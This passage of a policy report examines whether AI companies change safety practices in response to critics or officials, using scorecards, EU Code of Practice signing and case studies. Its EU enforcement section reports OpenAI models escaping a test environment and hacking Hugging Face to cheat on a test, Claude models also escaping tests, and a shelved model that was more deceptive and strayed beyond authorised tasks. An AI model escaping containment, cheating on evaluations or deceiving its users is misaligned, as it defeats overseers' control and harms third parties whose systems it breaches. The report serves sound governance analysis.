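Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, though many got full marks only because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for weights, but the company scores average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show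 that they shared non-public information with the government.

These scores do not show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company earned the same point for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Some of the 16 companies hardly build models, so the promise about model weights barely applied to them. The graders were also sometimes generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

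### What safety frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research non-profit, graded what companies had promised rather than what they did. They scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, rating each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

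Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low marks are not surprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched whichever of the 12 frameworks did best on each criterion.

| What the criteria cover | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
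|---|---|---|
| Who decides, advises and checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could improve without any new science, for instance by appointing a senior risk officer or having internal auditors check that staff follow the framework. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These steps need not cost much, but each would give someone the standing to object to a launch, which may be why companies avoid them.

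Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control over a model, most described research plans rather than safeguards. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development.

This vagueness weakens SB 53's penalty for violating a framework, because it is hard to break a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for companies' own planning than for holding them to account. Their scores measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company kept it.

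### Two regular indices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave grades, which the institute averaged on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute is also a critic of the companies and wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on them.

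*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

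The table shows three of the scorecards alongside companies' decisions on the EU's Code of Practice. A dash means the researchers did not grade the company.

| Company | EU Code | Wang and colleagues, % | Future of Life Institute, 0–4.3 | Wan and colleagues, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 80 | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 83 | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google | Signed | 77 | 2.01 | 41 |
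| Microsoft | Signed | 73 | – | – |
| Amazon | Signed | 67 | – | 39 |
| Mistral | Signed | – | 0.33 | 18 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | – | 0.65 | 14 |
| Meta | Refused | 67 | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | – | 0.87 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | – | 0.47 | 32 |

If xAI counts as a signatory, signatories averaged about 45 on the transparency index and the other companies about 34. On the safety index, the four companies that signed all three chapters averaged 1.82, and the four that signed none, including the Chinese developer Z.ai (0.88), averaged 0.89. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for that whole difference. Mistral, the other company that signed all three chapters, came last.

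### Visible documents and hidden practices

The grades fit the prediction that companies respond mostly with cheap, visible measures. All 16 companies in the White House study publicly described what their models could do, which also promotes the models, while 11 offered no evidence that they protected the model weights. On the safety index, eight of the nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for assessing risks, and Meta got the same grade for both. The experts found that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Hardly any company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

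Graders who rely on public documents cannot tell a missing practice from a secret one, so they can give a fairly safe but secretive industry the same score as a careless but open one. For example, if 60% of companies protected their model weights properly and 28% of those published the details, a grader would find evidence of protection at about 17% of companies. The result would be the same if only 20% protected their weights and 85% of those published the details.

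Some evidence suggests that the low score partly reflects companies not disclosing what they do. Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies now disclose how they prevent theft of their models, and say their index prompted some of these disclosures. They graded a different set of companies and asked an easier question, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, some of these companies probably had the protections all along. The companies responded to academics who had no power to fine them, but publishing a description is about the easiest response available.

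The Future of Life Institute does not grade spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and it has to assume that company reports are truthful. Inspectors with legal powers could look beyond what companies disclose. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models.

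Promises to pause are a better test because they are public and would be expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, these four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

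Companies produced more paperwork while weakening their most demanding promise, which was to pause development. Secrecy cannot explain this pattern, since both changes were public. We would expect it if companies respond to officials on the matters officials monitor. But competition could also have led companies to weaken the promise without any political influence, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals.

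### Political engagement and high scores

Lobbying budgets do not predict safety grades among the five companies with both a 2025 lobbying total and a place on the 2026 safety index. Meta spent the most and came fourth, while Anthropic came first with a far smaller budget. The rank correlation between spending and grades is 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orders match exactly. There is no sign that the biggest spenders are the most careful, but five companies are too few to establish much.

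The kind of engagement seems to matter more. The institute's experts credited Anthropic with generally constructive positions on safety laws and criticised OpenAI and Google for more hostile ones, and the companies finished in that order. However, policy engagement is part of what the index grades. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its experts leads a group that lobbies for AI regulation. A company therefore gets some credit for agreeing with the graders about legislation, which makes the index poor evidence that such companies are also safer.

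Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies. A small part of this gap arises because companies earned one of the 30 indicators largely by being members. The Forum has also published guidance partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but six of the first seven were Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, so signing early does not seem to be associated with a high score without Forum membership.

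The Forum's advantage disappears on the transparency index, where its members averaged 38 and the other companies 42. The contrast is sharper between OpenAI, which scored 83% on the White House commitments and 35 on transparency, and IBM, which scored 53% and 95. Forum members apparently do well on the list that a government asked them to follow but no better than others on a broader list that academics wrote, which is roughly the pattern that policy ambition would produce.

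There are other explanations. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, a subject that takes up much of the researchers' index but little of the White House text. IBM's customers are mainly businesses, which want to know what is in a model before they build on it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Customers may therefore have done more than officials to make companies transparent.

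Regulatory exposure alone does not easily explain the scores, since companies that sell in the same markets under much the same laws scored anywhere from 14 to 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. A company's own political stakes could still influence that choice, but the index does not measure them.

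### Why signing need not explain the gap

Signatories of the EU Code scored 11 points higher than other companies on the transparency index, but most of that gap must have existed before anyone could sign. Companies wrote their reports for the index in May and June 2025, and the Code came out on 10 July. Wan and colleagues, one of whom also helped to write the Code, believe that it had not affected the scores. Companies had been reading drafts for months, though, and might have prepared early. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation, which matches one of the Code's four main dangers, to its safety framework.

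The most likely reason is self-selection, since a company that already does most of what a code requires gives up little by signing it. Imagine six companies whose practices score 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and a code that requires 50. If companies sign only when they are within ten points of the requirement, the first three will sign. The signatories average 50 and the others average 20, a gap of 30 points before any company has changed its practices. The third company then improves from 40 to 50 because it signed, which raises the signatories' average to about 53. Someone grading the companies after that would find a gap of about 33 points, only about three of which were caused by signing.

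The effort a company puts into dealing with the graders also distorts scores based on documents. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the transparency index averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. After seeing their first scores, companies corrected or added information and gained nearly ten points on average, almost as much as the gap between signatories and others.

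Signatories were also somewhat more likely to have written their own reports, so it is fairer to compare companies that did so separately from those that did not. Signatories led by about eight points among companies that wrote their own reports and by two among the rest. The differences also depend heavily on individual companies. Excluding IBM reduces the overall gap from 11 points to four, and also excluding AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring company that did not sign, raises it to 12.

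Size could matter too, because a large company can afford staff to write policies, answer questionnaires and negotiate with EU regulators, which would raise both its score and its chance of signing. But size cannot fully explain the scores, since Apple came last on the White House commitments and Anthropic outscored Google, a much larger company, on all three scorecards in the table.

Another problem with the safety index is that signing the Code is one of its indicators, but this makes little difference. If we leave out the area that contains this indicator and average the other five grades, full signatories still lead by about one grade point. The experts seem to have judged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better at almost everything, and those companies also happened to sign.

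A better test is whether signatories improved more than other companies after signing. The transparency index can't be used for this yet because so many of its questions changed in 2025, but the safety index's grades from December 2025 and July 2026 allow a rough comparison. Of the four companies in both editions that had signed at least part of the Code, Anthropic and Google kept their grades, and OpenAI and xAI dropped. Meta, which had refused to sign, was the only one of the eight companies to improve, and the experts noticed a change in its attitude to risk after its leadership changed.

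This comparison probably understates what the Code can do. Companies may have made their main changes before December 2025, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use in between. It also stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

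## Before and after official action

Scorecards can show that a company's practices improved, but not why. Dates help narrow down the cause. If a company changes something before officials act, their action cannot have caused the change, although the company may have anticipated it. If the change comes afterwards, critics may still deserve some credit, since large companies often take weeks to respond to complaints. The most useful cases are those in which a company ignored a complaint for months and then acted on it within days after an official step, or fixed a fault before any official had heard of it.

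### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In early August 2025, Reuters sent Meta questions about "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that the rules let the bots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages permitting romantic roleplay with children after receiving the questions.

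Reuters published on 14 August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. In his opening letter, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light". His complaint also confirms that Meta acted before the Senate did. A journalist with a leaked document got the passages removed within two weeks.

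Meta gave up very little by making the deletion, and it could easily guess how senators would react once the story ran. Reuters also reported that Meta had not revised other passages its reporter had flagged. The part Meta deleted, on sexual talk with children, was the most likely to bring in legislators and prosecutors, which suggests political caution, but it was also the most likely to disgust parents and advertisers.

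Meta first answered the inquiry by defending itself. ARY News' *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "clear policies" prohibiting content that sexualises children. In a letter of 19 August, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), more senators complained about a lack of transparency and misinformation as well as the risks to children.

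At the end of August, Meta changed its chatbots so they would no longer discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reports that Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes". BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* places these changes after criticism from both parties and a letter from 44 state attorneys general. But the news story and the Senate inquiry were only a day apart, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

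Meta later replaced the interim measures with stricter ones. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial against it in New Mexico, the company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether while it built a new version. This was a much larger concession than deleting a few lines.

Letters from politicians had achieved less when they had no leaked document to cite. On 27 September 2023, Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg urging Meta to hold back its chatbots until it understood how they affected young users, but Meta went ahead. In the Office of Senator Markey's later *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, he complained that Meta had not revised its rules until Reuters exposed them. The 2023 letter was a form of official attention, but a single senator cannot fine a company or stop a launch. Hawley could at least demand documents as a subcommittee chairman, and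 on 18 September 2025 he sent similar demands to other technology companies.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The plan would have ended the non-profit's control over that arm. In April 2025 *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from former employees, academics and non-profit groups, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, crediting conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices.

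OpenAI reversed course less than two weeks after the letter, but Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the restructuring since 2024. The critics also addressed the letter to the officials rather than to OpenAI, evidently because they thought the company would listen to people who could block the deal. The dates are consistent with that view.

The safety promises came later. On 5 September 2025 Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI about deaths that had followed long conversations with its chatbot. They made clear that safety would be part of their review. On 28 October both let the restructuring go ahead, and OpenAI accepted conditions that included the following:

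- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security matters, directors of the commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.

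OpenAI gave up less than this list suggests, because it had already announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch. The conditions turned that voluntary arrangement into a promise to two law enforcement officials, and they require OpenAI to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. In return, OpenAI got a structure that made it much easier to raise money.

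Here the officials controlled something worth billions to the company and could withhold it. That makes this the clearest trade among these cases, but it is unusual because few regulators have that much leverage over a developer. It is harder to judge how far the promises bind OpenAI, because outsiders can check who sits on which board but not whether directors disregard shareholders' interests when a safety question comes up.

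### xAI's limits on Grok's image editing

Critics had complained about Grok long before any regulator stepped in. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would respond to public requests on X to undress women in photographs. In August The Verge showed that xAI's image and video tool produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift. xAI kept developing the tools, and in late December 2025 large numbers of X users began asking Grok to show real women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or less clothing. When reporters asked xAI for comment, they got an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

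Officials then acted in quick succession:

| Date in January 2026 | Official step | Change at X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers refer the images to prosecutors | |
| 5 | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, demands an explanation | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | Only paying subscribers can create or edit images through Grok's replies on X |
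| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Grok's account on X stops editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
| 26 | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

About 36 weeks passed between the 404 Media report and the second change. If xAI had been equally likely to act in any of those weeks, there would have been about a 6% chance of its acting in the two weeks after officials first stepped in, so the timing is unlikely to be luck. But public anger also peaked in those two weeks, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have hurt X more than most fines.

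The form of the restrictions is better evidence of X's motives than their timing. Along with the general ban on editing, X announced that it would stop users generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images were illegal. A company worried about penalties would have good reason to tie the restriction to local law, while one worried about its customers or ethics would have little. The first restriction, on 9 January, left the feature available to anyone who subscribed.

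The changes were only partly effective. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even after they told it the subjects did not consent. IBTimes UK reported that an investigation in June found explicit images on the platform. Despite the restrictions, the EU also adopted a stricter law, amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect.

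### Safety frameworks and an alleged breach

xAI also took its time over its safety framework. It had promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and published a draft in February 2025, with a promise to finish it within three months. In May The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the deadline had passed. In July researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Both the finished framework and a Grok 4 report are dated 20 August 2025. By then the AI Act's duties had applied for less than three weeks, and xAI had just agreed to sign the Code's safety chapter.

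The next version of xAI's framework is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had published a separate document for the law on 19 December. These dates suggest that the companies acted more to comply with the law than to satisfy critics, who had been asking for months.

Meta's changes line up less closely with legal deadlines. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, shortly before the European duties began, but introduced a replacement in April 2026 alongside its model Muse Spark. SB 53 had been in force for three months by then, so the second change fits a product launch at least as well as a legal deadline.

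An early test of whether a lab has to follow its own framework came in February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project alleged that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which forbids a company from breaking its own framework.

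OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. Its tests suggested that this model lacked that ability. OpenAI's reading may well be the intended one, but the dispute shows how much a company gains when it gets to interpret unclear wording. The Midas Project itself could not sue.

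On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) distinguished this public framework from its older Preparedness Framework, which covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document may make OpenAI's legal duties easier for outsiders to find. Keeping the two frameworks separate could also help the company argue that some of its promises are not legally binding. The document came nearly four months after the complaint and about two months before European enforcement, so it is unclear from the date whether OpenAI was responding to the complaint or preparing for enforcement.

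### The first months of EU enforcement

OpenAI published another account of its practices on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine it. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents OpenAI's work as in line with the Code. Most of the safety work it describes is older than the Code, including the 2023 Preparedness Framework and the use of outside testers. The clearest new work concerns the separate labelling code, under which OpenAI was extending its marking of AI-generated content from images to audio. The post is better evidence that OpenAI wanted to look ready for enforcement than that enforcement had changed its practices.

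A section on cybersecurity describes how OpenAI was helping European defenders but omits an incident involving its own models that month. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic's Claude models also escaped from tests that summer.

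OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face hack in July, before the Commission could fine it for staying silent. It may have had reasons other than goodwill, because Hugging Face could have gone public itself and the AI Act already required providers to report serious incidents. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

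The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, who represented providers during the year before enforcement, found the AI Office very cooperative then.

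Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how they handle safety recommendations from outside, which makes responsiveness itself something a regulator inspects. A company that ignores a researcher's warning may now have to explain why to an office that can fine it for a misleading answer, which gives critics more leverage than they had in 2025.

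The wider round of requests mostly concerned copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv adds that the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. If a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second, and the company can be fined if it does not answer that one.

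### Whether signing the Code made a difference

Before enforcement began, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* listed the treatment of signatories among the early choices that would shape the system. It is still not publicly known whether the AI Office treats non-signatories differently. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the August safety questions. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

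Virkkunen's partial explanation suggests that contact with the AI Office mattered more than signing the Code. Some providers received no safety request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. The copyright requests went to companies that had failed to publish or reply. Signatories may find such dialogue easier, since the Code gives both sides an agreed list to discuss. But a non-signatory could presumably also have avoided a request by talking to the AI Office regularly, and a company that signed but neglected its paperwork could have received one.

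Signing all three chapters did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from formal requests after the summer's incidents. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the Commission's expert advisers held a special meeting on models escaping control and on how far developers can monitor them.

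Meta might have been a useful comparison, because it had refused to sign the Code and, as Borak notes, its models were also involved in hacking incidents. But the reports of the October and November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have considered Meta's incidents less serious, questioned Meta privately, or not reached it yet. Without knowing which, nobody can tell whether refusing helped Meta, hurt it or made no difference.

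In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company could answer the first two questions from its records, but the third may require new research.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. So far, official pressure has clearly produced information. The Commission has asked the companies whether that pressure has also produced safer testing, but they have not published their answers.

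The law may not cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and the escapes happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubted this. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic were less likely to be fined than the headlines suggested, and their voluntary documents look more like an attempt to keep the AI Office's goodwill.

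### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The next day OpenAI's president signed the White House pledge.

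Shelving a finished model is the most expensive step in any of these cases, but no critic is known to have asked OpenAI to withhold this one, and outsiders could hardly have asked before they knew how it performed. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it, since a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want one that deceives it or strays from its task.

Politics could still have influenced the decision. Two months earlier OpenAI's models had hacked another company, and the AI Office had begun asking developers about their security. A second escape, by a model that had already failed its tests, would have been very hard to explain to officials in Brussels or Washington, so OpenAI may have applied its standards more strictly. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

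The date of the news report cannot show whether official attention influenced OpenAI's decision. The White House pledge took shape within about a week, and OpenAI must have tested the model before then, so the pledge is unlikely to have caused the tests or their results. It might have affected when OpenAI announced the decision. Internal records would help more, especially if they showed that OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results when fewer officials were watching. The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

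### Sorting the cases

The table treats Meta's two changes separately, since they came at different times and cost different amounts.

| Change | Criticism | Official step | Company's change | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta deletes rules allowing romantic roleplay with children | Early August 2025 | 15 August 2025 | Before 14 August 2025 | Very low | Moved at criticism |
| OpenAI accepts safety conditions on its restructuring | From December 2024 | Review from 2024; letter on 5 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Low to moderate | Moved at official action |
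| xAI limits Grok's image editing | From May 2025 | From 2 January 2026 | 9 and 14 January 2026 | Moderate | Moved at official action |
| xAI completes and revises its safety framework | May and July 2025 | 2 August 2025 and 1 January 2026, when legal duties began | 20 August and 31 December 2025 | Low | Moved at official action |
| Meta restricts its chatbots for teenagers | 14 August 2025 | 15 August 2025 | Late August 2025 | Moderate | Unclear |
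| OpenAI explains how it meets SB 53 and the Code | February 2026 | 2 August 2026, when EU powers began | 28 May and 31 July 2026 | Low | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic respond to the hacking incidents | July 2026 onwards | Requests in October and November 2026 | Voluntary documents before October; changes in practice not public | Unknown | Unclear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None specific to the model | AI Office requests on 24 August 2026; White House pledge on 29 September | Reported on 28 September 2026 | High | Unclear |

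Only the first change clearly came before official action, and it was also the easiest to make. Two of the three cases in the next group come from xAI, so they may reflect that company's attitude to critics more than the industry's. The third is OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, which depended on an approval that most companies never need.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the disputes that reached officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critics raise 100 problems and companies quietly fix 60 of them within a week. Officials take up 10 of the other 40, and companies then fix eight of those. The remaining 30 are never fixed. Someone who studied only the 10 disputes that reached officials would conclude that companies act only under official pressure, although criticism alone had produced 60 of the 68 repairs. They would also think companies fix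 80% of problems rather than 68%, and would miss the 30 complaints that neither companies nor officials took up.
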